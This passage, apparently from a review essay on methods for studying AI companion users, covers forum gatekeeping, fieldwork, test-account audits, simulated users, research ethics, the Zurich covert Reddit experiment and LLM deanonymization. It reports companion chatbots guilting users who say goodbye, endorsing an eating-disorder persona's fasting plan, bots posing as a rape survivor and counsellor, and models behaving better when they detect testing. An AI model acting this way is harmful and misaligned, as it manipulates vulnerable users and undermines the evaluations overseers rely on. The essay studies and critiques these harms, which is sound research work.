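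The moderators have a reasonable case for the rule. Chris, a moderator with a ChatGPT partner and a human girlfriend, told Information Age that some early members claimed their AI was conscious or had "telepathic abilities". He thinks people stay healthier if they understand the technology, which he calls "ruining the magic". He believes the companion effectively stops existing when the app closes, though the feelings are real.

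People who know the rule learn to word their posts to avoid breaking it. In *r/MyBoyfriendIsAI*, a personal blog post critical of the forum, metmerthe notes that some members often write that their partner knows them, cares about them and may even desire them, but seldom say outright that it is conscious. A language model searching for claims of consciousness would miss most of these posts. A fieldworker who has read the same member's posts for months can ask her privately what she means by "he knows me".

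Lee and colleagues both collected posts and interviewed people, so their study shows how the two methods differ. They gathered 41,867 posts and comments from the forum and sorted them by topic with software. A third of the discussion was about changes to the AI models and how to cope with them. The interviews took place on Zoom, where Rule 8 does not apply. One participant described "two camps of people", those who think a chatbot only reflects what someone puts into it and those who suspect there is something more. Another said that people who raise the second possibility on Reddit are told "you're mentally ill, go touch grass".

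The rule still affected the study. The moderators worried that survey questions about how human a companion seemed would imply that AI is conscious, so the team cut them from the versions for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/AIRelationships. Only people recruited elsewhere, such as from a Discord server, TikTok and two other subreddits, answered those questions, so the survey has no data on this subject from the forum whose rule makes the subject hardest to study. Lee and colleagues state which questions they removed, so readers can allow for the gap.

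Interviewing current members would reveal only part of what the rule hides. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 members believe that their companion is conscious. Forty of them leave because of the rule, and the other 60 stay but never say so directly. A search of the posts would find none of them. Interviews with 96 of the remaining 960 members, chosen at random, would find about six believers if everyone answered frankly. The fieldworker would estimate 6%, which is much closer to the original 10% than zero is, but still too low because the people who left are missing.

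Many people do seem to have left. In the New York magazine article *Mine Is Really Alive*, Shapiro (2025) writes that r/MyBoyfriendIsAI "splintered, and splintered again" amid death threats and accusations of mental illness. Other forums have removed people. According to 404 Media, the moderators of r/accelerate, a subreddit for AI enthusiasts, announced that they had been quietly banning members who thought they had created a god or become one.

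Such bans may protect the members who stay. They may also send the banned person somewhere nobody will disagree with them, and they remove some of the people a researcher studying delusions most needs to meet. To find out which effect is larger, a fieldworker could stay in touch with both banned and remaining members and compare them six months later. No one seems to have done this yet.

### What fieldworkers have found

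Long ethnographies of companion users are scarce. Most studies that use the term combine reading a forum with interviews or with the researcher's own experience of the app. *The AI companion who cares* combines a study of Replika's Reddit forum, an analysis of interviews with the company's founder and the researcher's account of using the app. It concludes that Replika may relieve loneliness for a while but also reinforce the idea that people should manage loneliness alone. In *Digital Mirrors*, Kouros and Papa interviewed Replika users and observed them online, and found that many grew attached to a companion they saw as empathetic.

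*Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of the AI boyfriend on the Chinese app Soul, combines interviews with 16 people (mostly women), an analysis of the posts the company scripted for the character, and the first author's diary of a relationship with it. A researcher can keep such a diary without anyone's permission, but it records the experience of one person who knew it was research, so it is better for forming questions than for answering them.

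Pang and colleagues' seven months on rednote come closest to long fieldwork. Members found one another through hashtags, so the team needed individuals to agree to take part but did not need a forum moderator's permission. The researchers contacted more than 200 people who posted about AI romance, advertised in three waves, and interviewed 30 participants for a total of 62 hours. Most used ChatGPT or Chinese apps such as Xingye, Doubao and Maoxiang. Their AI relationships had lasted between one and 58 months, and ten of the participants also had a human partner.

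The three main researchers were partly insiders. All had long experience of romance games and similar media, two had tried intimacy with an AI, and they told participants so. Several participants were relieved not to have to defend themselves. Other interviewers had asked some participants whether they had been too lonely when they started.

The main finding is what the team calls the AI amplifier effect. A chatbot that offers no resistance intensifies whatever emotional state the person brings to it, so the same product helps one person recover and makes another more dependent and withdrawn. This would explain why studies disagree about whether companions help or harm. But the researchers relied on people's memories of their state of mind before the relationship began, and someone who is unhappy now may remember having been unhappy then.

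Participant selection also favoured relationships that were going well. Everyone had to be in an ongoing relationship and to have written at least ten posts or comments about it, which excluded people who had been hurt and left. The researchers acknowledge that their familiarity with virtual romance could make them too favourable. Three people coded the longest interviews separately, and the team looked for passages that contradicted its themes. A coder who disliked the idea of AI romance would have been a stronger check on this bias.

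Lee and colleagues were outsiders. None of them had an AI partner, and they interviewed people in North and South America, Europe and Oceania. Both teams still found that changes made by the company disrupted people's relationships, and their different starting points make this finding more credible than either study would alone. Lee and colleagues also found that new restrictions rarely ended a relationship. People looked for ways around them or moved the companion to another company's model, which they call "porting". If companionship falls on a company's product after it adds a safety feature, the users may therefore only have moved elsewhere.

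*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) analysed what young people wrote to one another on Character.AI's official Discord server. The researchers had approval from their university and removed usernames from what they published. They grouped the young people's uses of Character.AI into feeling better, having fun and working out who they are.

The researchers chose the server because it is one of the few public places where young people discuss these characters without adults or researchers directing the conversation. But a company's official server is not a neutral setting, and the researchers say its members are unusually engaged. The study is therefore good evidence of what keen young users do, but weak evidence about harm.

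Shorter studies can be enough for narrower questions. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people in two weeks, some of them recruited through the subreddit r/ReplikaOfficial. They found that people confided freely in their companions, yet remained wary of the companies and felt they had little control over their data. Two weeks would not be enough to see how someone comes to believe that a chatbot is alive.

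### The problem of permission

In a company-run forum, a moderator can refuse a researcher access, or grant it and then expel her when she starts asking about self-harm. A moderator can also steer the study in ways that are harder to notice, such as suggesting contented members when she asks for introductions. If the moderator asks to see her questions, the awkward ones may be dropped, and she has a lot to lose by objecting after six months of work.

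Moderators sometimes refuse researchers access. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) surveyed Replika users when negative posts on the app's subreddits were at a record high. Shortly after the survey ended, the moderators of the main Replika subreddits stopped letting researchers post studies because so many academics were asking. There is no sign that the moderators were hiding anything, but later researchers still lost access because earlier ones had exhausted the members' patience.

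The ban either did not cover every forum or did not last, since Chiu and Foote were recruiting on r/ReplikaOfficial in early 2025. There seems to be no published account of a company expelling a researcher from a companion forum, but expulsions may go unreported because a team that has lost its field site often has nothing to publish.

A researcher who enters without disclosure avoids the gatekeeper but deceives the members, who have particular reasons to object. Lee and colleagues' interviewees increasingly preferred private or invitation-only groups because of harassment and trolling in public ones, and about half of them had described past trauma. A researcher who joins such a group under a false identity is doing what the group was set up to prevent. If members find out, they may never trust a researcher again. Reddit's moderators are already wary after University of Zurich researchers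 secretly posted AI-written comments in another community. Reading a public forum without announcing it is less serious, but a researcher who does so cannot honestly ask members questions.

Even without a moderator in the forum, companies can influence who takes part through their chatbots. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 people from Reddit, rednote and Discord communities for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*. Some potential participants consulted their AI partner before deciding, and several declined as a result. People who let a chatbot decide whether they talk to a researcher may be among the most dependent, so interview studies probably underrepresent them. Other potential participants were ashamed to talk, but many agreed after the researchers explained the study and its ethics approval.

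The best protection against steering is probably to write down the questions before approaching anyone and publish both that list and the final one. Readers can then see what changed, as they can with the questions that Lee and colleagues cut. A researcher should also refuse to start if a gatekeeper demands the right to approve the results.

### Ways around a company gatekeeper

Volunteer-run forums are the obvious alternative. Their moderators usually have no product to protect, and Lee and colleagues' experience suggests that they will help a team that consults them early. But they care about the community's reputation, and Rule 8 shows that volunteers can restrict a subject as firmly as a company might. Other forums have different rules and are worth looking for. Lemmy, a network of independently run forums, hosts *AI Companions*, which allows criticism of AI companionship from people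 who understand why others use it. But it has only about 530 readers, so a fieldworker may meet the same dozen people every week.

On breakaway forums, researchers can find people who experienced the original forum's moderation. Some may have kept screenshots of posts that moderators removed. These forums are small. The study of teenagers by Namvarpour and colleagues drew its quotations from 2,254 posts on r/CharacterAI and only 95 on CharacterAICritics, CharacterAIrunaways and CharacterAIrevolution combined. Ninety-five posts are too few for comparing rates but could lead to a dozen interviews. Because members of these forums are often angry, researchers should ask for screenshots that support their accounts.

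Once researchers have contact details for people who have left a community, they can follow them without going through a gatekeeper. Ayrin, the founder of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, spent up to 56 hours a week with Leo, her partner on ChatGPT. The New York Times photographed her in December 2024. When it returned to her story about a year later, she had stopped dating Leo and found something more fulfilling, according to The Star's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2026). Anyone who studied only her early posts would have concluded that the chatbot had absorbed her permanently.

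One case does not show that such attachments usually fade. To find out, a fieldworker could ask every interviewee for an email address unconnected to the forum and contact them all every three months, whether or not they still post. The two papers on young adults and Ma and colleagues' study included people whose AI relationships had ended, but relied mostly on their recollections.

Members can also work as paid, trained co-researchers who help choose the questions, conduct interviews and interpret the results. No published companion study seems to have given members all of these roles. Pang and colleagues had insiders on the team, and Lee and colleagues had moderators revise the questions, but academics ran both studies. A future study might recruit one person from each of the "two camps", along with someone who has quit. They would know which words to search for, and might be able to interview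 people who will not talk to a university.

Co-researchers would be taking notes on their friends, so they should interview only people who have agreed to it and never report on private conversations they were already part of. They may also play down harm to protect a community they value, or exaggerate it if a chatbot hurt them. Having a member and an outsider code the same interviews separately would show where their judgments differ. Those differences are worth discussing in the published paper, because a disagreement about whether something counts as harm may be more informative than a high kappa score.

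## Tests of companion apps with researchers' own accounts

Researchers can also open an account on a companion app and talk to the chatbot themselves. The methods so far all depend on users who are willing to post, answer questions or hand over their conversations. Test accounts often have an invented name, age and history. The researchers send messages that they or a language model wrote, save the replies and code them for harm, much as they would forum posts. They do not need permission from the company or a moderator, and no vulnerable person has to receive a harmful reply.

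Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi by hand in November 2025. They reset their phones to factory settings and opened accounts that nobody could trace to a team member. One researcher then followed the same script on each app, signing up, trying the free features, buying a subscription and cancelling it. The team also recorded what each app sent after 4 and 25 hours of silence.

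All five apps used dark patterns, meaning designs that steer people against their own interests. HiWaifu played an unskippable full-screen advertisement each time the user opened a chat. Paradot announced that it was creating memories of the user, then asked for payment to see them. Donated logs would normally miss these designs because they appear outside the conversation. When the researcher wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." The team sent this message only once per app, so the test can't show how often Nomi replies this way.

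Linky also lets people message one another, and the researchers could not always tell whether a message came from a person or an AI character. A test account on an app like that may deceive a real user.

Some researchers skip the app and test the underlying model through an API. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used simulated vulnerable users to test nine models this way, in conversations of up to ten turns. This makes models easy to compare, but it leaves out the character, memory and filters that a companion company adds.

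### Nine invented users on Replika

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, used a five-step procedure that automated the user's side of the conversation.

1. Language models wrote profiles of people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder, and of an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist chose the best version of each. With a man and a woman for every type except the incel, there were nine profiles.
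2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played each person. The researchers chose it partly because it rarely broke character to refuse or recommend a helpline.
3. Each persona had a paid Replika account in boyfriend or girlfriend mode and began with about 40 exchanges of getting to know each other, since a companion may treat a new account differently.
4. Each persona then went through nine scenarios of about 15 exchanges. Four concerned its own condition, and five, such as infidelity and sharing bank details, were the same for everyone. Another program checked that each message suited the persona and scenario, and had about a quarter of them rewritten.
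5. GPT-5 labelled each Replika reply as harmful or not.

This design produced 25 different scenarios, 81 scenario conversations and 1,674 exchanges, including the small talk. The paper reports that 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, though its figures for the five types of persona add up to about 14.2%. Some 90.9% of replies supported or echoed what the persona had written, and only 1.4% refused or set a limit. After a persona announced an intention to do something risky, 65.8% of replies were harmful. (The text calls this a share of all harmful replies, but it appears to be a rate.)

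Replika did worst with eating disorders, where 26.6% of its replies were harmful. When one persona wanted to eat nothing the next day, Replika answered, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." It told a depressed persona who was withdrawing from people, "You don't need anyone else." Yet none of its replies were harmful in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts. Replika may detect explicit mentions of suicide but miss dangers that a user presents as self-discipline or loyalty.

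The percentages for single scenarios are based on very few conversations. The highest, 62.5%, is 20 harmful replies out of 32, apparently from two conversations. If one of them had gone differently early on, the figure could have been much lower. Running each scenario 20 times would show how much the figure varies. The overall rate also depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. Risky sexual roleplay alone produced about 70 of the roughly 237 harmful replies, so readers can learn little from the rate about what an ordinary user would encounter.

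The labels are another weakness. GPT-5 agreed with human coders on 86.8% of 250 exchanges, but if 14% of those replies were harmful, labelling every reply harmless would have agreed with them on 86%. The share of harmful replies that GPT-5 identified would be a more useful measure.

The researchers repeated the test on Character.AI with the same personas and judged 35.7% of its replies harmful. The gap between the apps is wide, but the result may depend on which of Character.AI's millions of user-made characters the personas talked to.

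### What companions do when a user says goodbye

Researchers can use a test account to see what an app does, and an experiment to see whether that affects people. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) did both in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

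In the audit, GPT-4o wrote four messages to a companion, then the researchers' software or staff sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two coders classified the companion's reply. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps. No real user was trying to leave in these chats, although the abstract calls the messages "real farewells".

The share of replies to farewells that were manipulative was 59.0% on PolyBuzz, 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, had none, which suggests that companion apps can avoid such replies. Most conversations end without a farewell. If the farewell rate and the average manipulation rate applied to the same app, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative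 reply to a farewell.

The researchers then built their own chatbot, Jessie. In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted with it for 15 minutes and sent a farewell, and Jessie gave a randomly assigned reply. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

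| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent after it | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something more to tell | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 48 |
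| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The hint worked best, and people sent an average of 3.6 more messages after it, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. It seems to have worked by making people curious, since it did not make them enjoy the conversation more. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint was as effective after five minutes of chat as after 15.

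Of the tactics, the hint also bothered people least. It did not significantly raise their intention to quit or complain to others, so studies of posts and app reviews will tend to miss it.

The effect is small in absolute terms, with the hint adding 82 seconds. The participants had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore such messages. The experiments show that these replies delay people's departure, but they do not show that the delay harms them.

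### Testing before and after an update

Researchers can measure what an update changes by sending the same messages before and after it, rather than relying on users' memories. The 2024 complaints that Character.AI's characters had become dull would have been easy to investigate if someone had been running the same 200 conversations every week.

The number of conversations determines how small a change the test can detect. Suppose 31% of an app's replies to farewells are manipulative, as on Replika. With 200 farewells before an update and 200 after, a fall to 20% would be clearly distinguishable from chance variation. A fall to 26% usually would not be, and detecting it reliably would take about 1,300 farewells before the update and 1,300 after.

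Researchers should test each farewell in a fresh conversation, and from a new account if the app remembers its users, as De Freitas and colleagues did for Replika. Because companies test features on only some users, researchers should spread the conversations over many accounts. Running the whole set twice before the update would show how much the results vary without it. Researchers should also keep some scripts unpublished, or the company could fix only the published cases.

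### What a short test leaves out

Each persona in the Replika study exchanged about 370 messages with the app, while the 19 harmed users whose logs Moore and colleagues analysed averaged about 20,600 each. A short test can't reproduce the nicknames, private jokes and stored memories that build up over thousands of messages. Chatbots may also behave worse as conversations get longer. When Moore and colleagues replayed old conversations, the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm more often with longer histories.

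Scripts also fix the user's side of the conversation in advance. A persona told to discuss skipping meals will do so for 15 exchanges, while a real person might change the subject, fall asleep or come back the next day feeling better. A test shows how the app responds to one kind of user, but not how many such users there are or how the replies would affect them.

### Whether simulated users talk like real ones

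The Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, objects that the whole approach relies on the untested assumption that an AI can imitate a human user. Testing this would take a large set of real chat logs, which researchers lack. The center also warns that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave better. Using an ordinary account on a commercial app should reduce this problem, though a model could still recognise the test if the persona writes like a machine.

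Early tests of whether simulated users can stand in for people have had mixed results. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that they can substitute effectively and cheaply for people in tests of AI assistants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on practical tasks and found the simulators too cooperative and rarely frustrated, which made the AI agents look more successful than they were with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also found simulated users easier to satisfy, although a simulator trained on real users' messages came closer to real behaviour.

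None of these studies concerned companionship, but *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) is relevant to it. Huang took real WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated, had a simulator write the user's next message, and compared it with the real one. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

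That simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a view judged incorrect, the simulator objected 58% of the time and real users 12%. A simulated user like this would argue with a chatbot that called a worthless theory brilliant, while most people would accept the compliment, so a test for delusional spirals could make the chatbot look safer than it is. Telling the simulator to believe the theory might solve this, but researchers would have to check. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to real users, so researchers can't assume that a result for one simulator applies to another.

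Juneja and Lomidze's personas scored in the severe range on standard questionnaires for their conditions, and human raters mostly agreed with the program that judged whether messages were in character. But a model given a description of a depressed person will score as depressed on a depression questionnaire. These checks show that the simulator followed its instructions, but not whether depressed people write to Replika that way.

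Researchers could settle much of this by repeating Huang's comparison on donated logs, counting how often simulated users and donors change the subject, dispute a compliment or say goodbye. The comparison needs real data, as the Center for Humane Technology says, but far less than a study of harm would, because each log contains hundreds or thousands of messages to compare. The logs should come from people like the simulated user. If that user has delusions, logs like those of the 19 harmed users would be a much better check than logs from ordinary Character.AI users.

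### Terms of service and legal protection

A researcher can break a company's rules just by opening a test account. Character.AI's terms require anyone who registers to give "accurate and complete information", according to ConductAtlas' copy of the *Character.ai Terms of Service*. A researcher who wants to see what the app shows a 15-year-old has to give a false age. Registering truthfully and inventing a character only in the chat may carry less risk of breaking the terms, since the app is designed for role-play.

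Automating the tests can also breach a company's terms of service. Anthropic, for example, bars people from using its services with a bot or script unless they use its API or have explicit permission. Most companion apps have no API, so Juneja and Lomidze used software that operates a web browser. They used few accounts and staggered the sessions to limit the burden on the companies.

They also cite US legal decisions in support of such research. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court found that researchers who planned to open fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination would not commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by breaking the sites' terms. The Supreme Court read the same Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research.

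This protection against prosecution in the United States is useful but incomplete. Other courts do not have to follow a district court's ruling, and the Justice Department can change its policy. A company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, as has happened to some social media researchers, and other countries have their own laws.

A company can remove most of the risk by promising not to sue or suspend people who test its product in good faith, an arrangement called a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of seven leading AI developers offered outside researchers comprehensive protection when assessed for a 2024 paper. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). It protects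 researchers only from companies that adopt it, so a team should check whether the app's owner has done so before opening an account. Without such a promise, the team should save each reply as it arrives, because the company could close the account and cut off access to its conversations.

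## Consent, privacy and participants' safety

A test account usually exposes only the researcher. The other ways of studying companion users involve real people's illnesses, sex lives and secrets. How far the rules protect those people depends partly on who the researcher works for.

### Rules for universities and for everyone else

The main US regulation for research on people is the Common Rule, which covers studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply its principles to all their research on people. An ethics board reviews a study before it starts and can reject it, or stop it later. Participants normally must give informed consent, which means they agree to take part after learning what the study involves, what could go wrong and that they can leave. A board may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the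 waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.

The regulation protects only "human subjects", meaning living people with whom researchers interact or about whom they obtain identifiable private information. Boards therefore often exempt studies of public posts. One board exempted *How the Internet Facilitates Adverse Childhood Experiences for Youth* (2024), a study of young people's posts about subjects such as self-harm and sexual assault, because the dataset contained no usernames or real names. The definition also excludes the dead, so when a family donates a dead relative's log, the rules may protect the family but not the person who wrote the messages.

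In the European Union, the GDPR applies to universities, companies and nonprofits. Article 9 forbids the use of data about a person's health or sex life unless an exception applies. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent, research under a national or EU law that includes safeguards, and information that the person has "manifestly made public". Lawyers could argue over whether a pseudonymous post in a small forum counts as manifestly made public. A companion log often contains both health and sexual information, so a European team should treat the whole file as sensitive.

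Journalists do not need an ethics board's approval, and the GDPR requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalism. A newspaper may print a username that a university would remove. A nonprofit that collects logs has no ethics board either, unless it takes federal money or works with a university. Independent researchers can pay a commercial board to review their study, and may have to do so to publish in a journal, but not to publish a blog post.

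### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-known recent dispute over covert research on Reddit shows that a study can go badly wrong even after an ethics committee has reviewed it. The study took place on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with nearly 4 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies they find persuasive.

In April 2024 researchers asked an ethics committee at the University of Zurich to review a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. One of its four studies would put chatbots into online forums. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging", according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. It advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This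 advice was not binding. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that it was not responsible for the experiment because the lead researcher began it only after leaving in September. The team still cited a university approval number when it later wrote to the forum's moderators.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the team's accounts replied to posts while appearing to be ordinary members. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft, describes three versions of the experiment, with each post assigned to one at random. In the generic version, language models saw only the post. In the personalised version, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, a model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply. The software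 produced 16 candidate replies for each post and chose the best, which the account posted ten minutes to three hours later. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

The instructions for the profiling model stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. None of them had. The chatbots posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, coded 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had let the moderators release, and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity or experience. Invented identities were therefore a routine part of the experiment, and the human reviewer let them through. (The draft, written before the experiment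 ended, counts 1,061 posts, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments.)

The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. These rates come from only 478 posts because the team excluded posts that had since disappeared. If people who found a reply upsetting were more likely to delete their post, the results under-represent them.

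The team told the moderators about the study on March 17, 2025. In a message that the CMV Mod Team (2025) quoted in *META*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication, apologise publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission before interacting with members. They also accused the team of switching from the "values based arguments" that the ethics committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

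The committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before experiments. It said it had no power to block publication. It considered the risks minimal and suppressing the results disproportionate. The moderators then told the members on April 26.

Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned all the accounts. It had already removed many of them, and the moderators could list only 13 of the 34 as still active. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and said they would never use the data again. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling but would first have to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals.

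### What the researchers got right

The researchers had a serious argument for not telling members of r/ChangeMyView about the chatbots in advance. Earlier experiments on AI persuasion mostly relied on paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, which may have changed how they behaved. Advance notice would have made members suspicious of every reply. The members had also asked strangers to change their minds. In a statement to the moderators, quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers added that malicious actors could already use the same technology to manipulate elections. In their draft, they report that no member raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments, which platforms have good reason to want to know.

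These points do not justify everything the team did. Realism may justify hiding which accounts are run by AI, but not inventing a rape survivor. The profiling was the greatest invasion of privacy, yet the personalised replies did only about as well as the generic ones. The claim of little harm is also weak, because the draft describes no follow-up with the people who received the replies. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, pointed to the members' reaction as evidence of harm. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

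Covert persuasion can also be studied with consent. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants agreed at the start to join a study that might expose them to persuasive information. This told them enough to make a choice without telling them which messages to distrust. However, the warning may have made them harder to persuade, which could partly explain the small effect.

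### Covert work among companion users

Deception would probably do more damage in a companion community than it did on r/ChangeMyView. Three of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied felt that someone was watching them, and a researcher who secretly joined their support group would in fact be watching them. A chatbot posing as a fellow member would be worse, because some members joined after a chatbot had convinced them that it was a person.

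Reading posts is different from intervening. The r/ChangeMyView moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first and objected particularly to "actively manipulating members" instead of observing data.

The moderators propose that researchers always get permission before interacting with members. In forums where the moderators work for the company, this rule would give the company a veto over research on its own product. Members are entitled to refuse, but the company has no obvious right to refuse for them. To respect both points, researchers can ask the moderators and, if they refuse, recruit the same kind of users elsewhere instead of entering the forum in disguise.

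Exposure of a covert study also harms other researchers. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research points out that companies have cited unethical studies as a reason to restrict legitimate ones, while also experimenting on their own users. After the Zurich case, Reddit did more to verify that its users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

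### Quoting posts that anyone can search for

In June 2024 a British team published a study of how people on r/schizophrenia described receiving their diagnosis. The team reported having ethics approval and anonymised the posts, but it had not contacted the moderators, whose rules require their approval for all research. Members objected, and the researchers apologised and retracted the paper. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that the moderators then polled the members, who voted to keep the rule. The moderators also offered a label for opting out of research, but nobody used it. Perhaps few individual members minded, or perhaps people with paranoia did not want a label that drew attention to them.

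A rule that members have endorsed is good evidence of what they expect, although defenders of the paper might fairly object that a moderator cannot consent on behalf of thousands of strangers. A researcher who ignores such a rule needs a better reason than convenience.

Research can also expose people who were hard to find before. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) argues that even when researchers did not cause the original exposure, they can amplify it by making information easier to discover and attribute. A post about sex with a chatbot may have had 40 readers, but once a newspaper covers the paper that quotes it, anyone can search for the quotation online. *Spinning words as disguise* notes that people can suffer embarrassment or harassment, or have to abandon a long-held pseudonym, even if nobody learns their real name.

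*Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* cites a survey of 727 studies that used Reddit. Of these, 28.5% quoted users directly, 9.4% gave usernames and only 2.5% tried to disguise the quotations. Disguising quotations often failed to hide their sources. Joseph Reagle, who studies online communities, searched for the original posts behind 19 reports that had reworded their quotations and found sources for 11 of the reports.

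Before publishing, a researcher can run the same check by rewording a quotation, searching for the new version on Google, Reddit and an outside archive, and rewording it again if the original appears. *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources* offers a script for this. However, rewording means readers no longer see what the person wrote. If a paraphrase changes "glow" to "love", for example, it removes the evidence that the user was avoiding the chatbot's filters. *How the Internet Facilitates Adverse Childhood Experiences for Youth* also added false details, which protects people better but leaves readers unsure which details are real.

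Researchers can share data without republishing the text. For *Decoding the Narratives* (2024), a study of drug experiences on Reddit, the team planned to release only the posts' identification numbers and its own labels. Anyone repeating the study has to fetch the posts again, so posts that their authors have deleted should not reappear unless an archive kept a copy. But the dataset shrinks over time. In the Zurich experiment, more than half of the posts had gone within months.

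### Re-identification by AI

Rewording a quotation protects against search engines, but a reader can still identify the speaker by piecing together facts. Language models can now do this cheaply. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The researchers gave an AI agent profiles of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It searched the web and named 11 of them, and nine of the names appeared to be correct. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the exact figure is uncertain.

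Scientists are easier to find than most people because their publications are online, so a better comparison for companion users may be the test that linked accounts across Reddit communities about films. When the system was set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it matched 2.8% of users, while the older method used for comparison matched none. Even that low rate would amount to 28 people in a forum of 1,000. The agent in the interview test cost $1 to $4 per person, so running it on all 237 people who donated Character.AI logs would cost less than $1,000.

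Researchers who interview users of AI companions often give each interviewee a number, list their age, job and country in a table, and attach the number to every quotation. An AI agent could combine these details to identify someone. Researchers can make this harder by reporting ages and jobs only as totals and leaving the numbers off the quotations, but then readers can't follow one person's story or notice when the most striking quotations all came from the same interview.

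Some of Moore and colleagues' participants had already appeared in prominent news stories. The team's published summaries of each log show readers what went wrong, but they could also help someone match a log to a news story. Participants who have spoken to reporters should know about this risk before they donate their logs.

Anonymization software cannot hide a donor from the company that made the chatbot. OpenAI holds the original ChatGPT conversations, so an employee could find the account by searching for one unusual sentence from a published log, even if every name had been replaced. Stanford University's agreement for using passages from Moore and colleagues' logs bans such matching, requires users to report leaks, and lets Stanford end access and demand that users destroy their copies. These terms deter careful people, but Stanford would have trouble detecting a violation inside a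 company. The ban also stops honest researchers from comparing the logs with other data, such as participants' medical records.

### Other people in a donor's log

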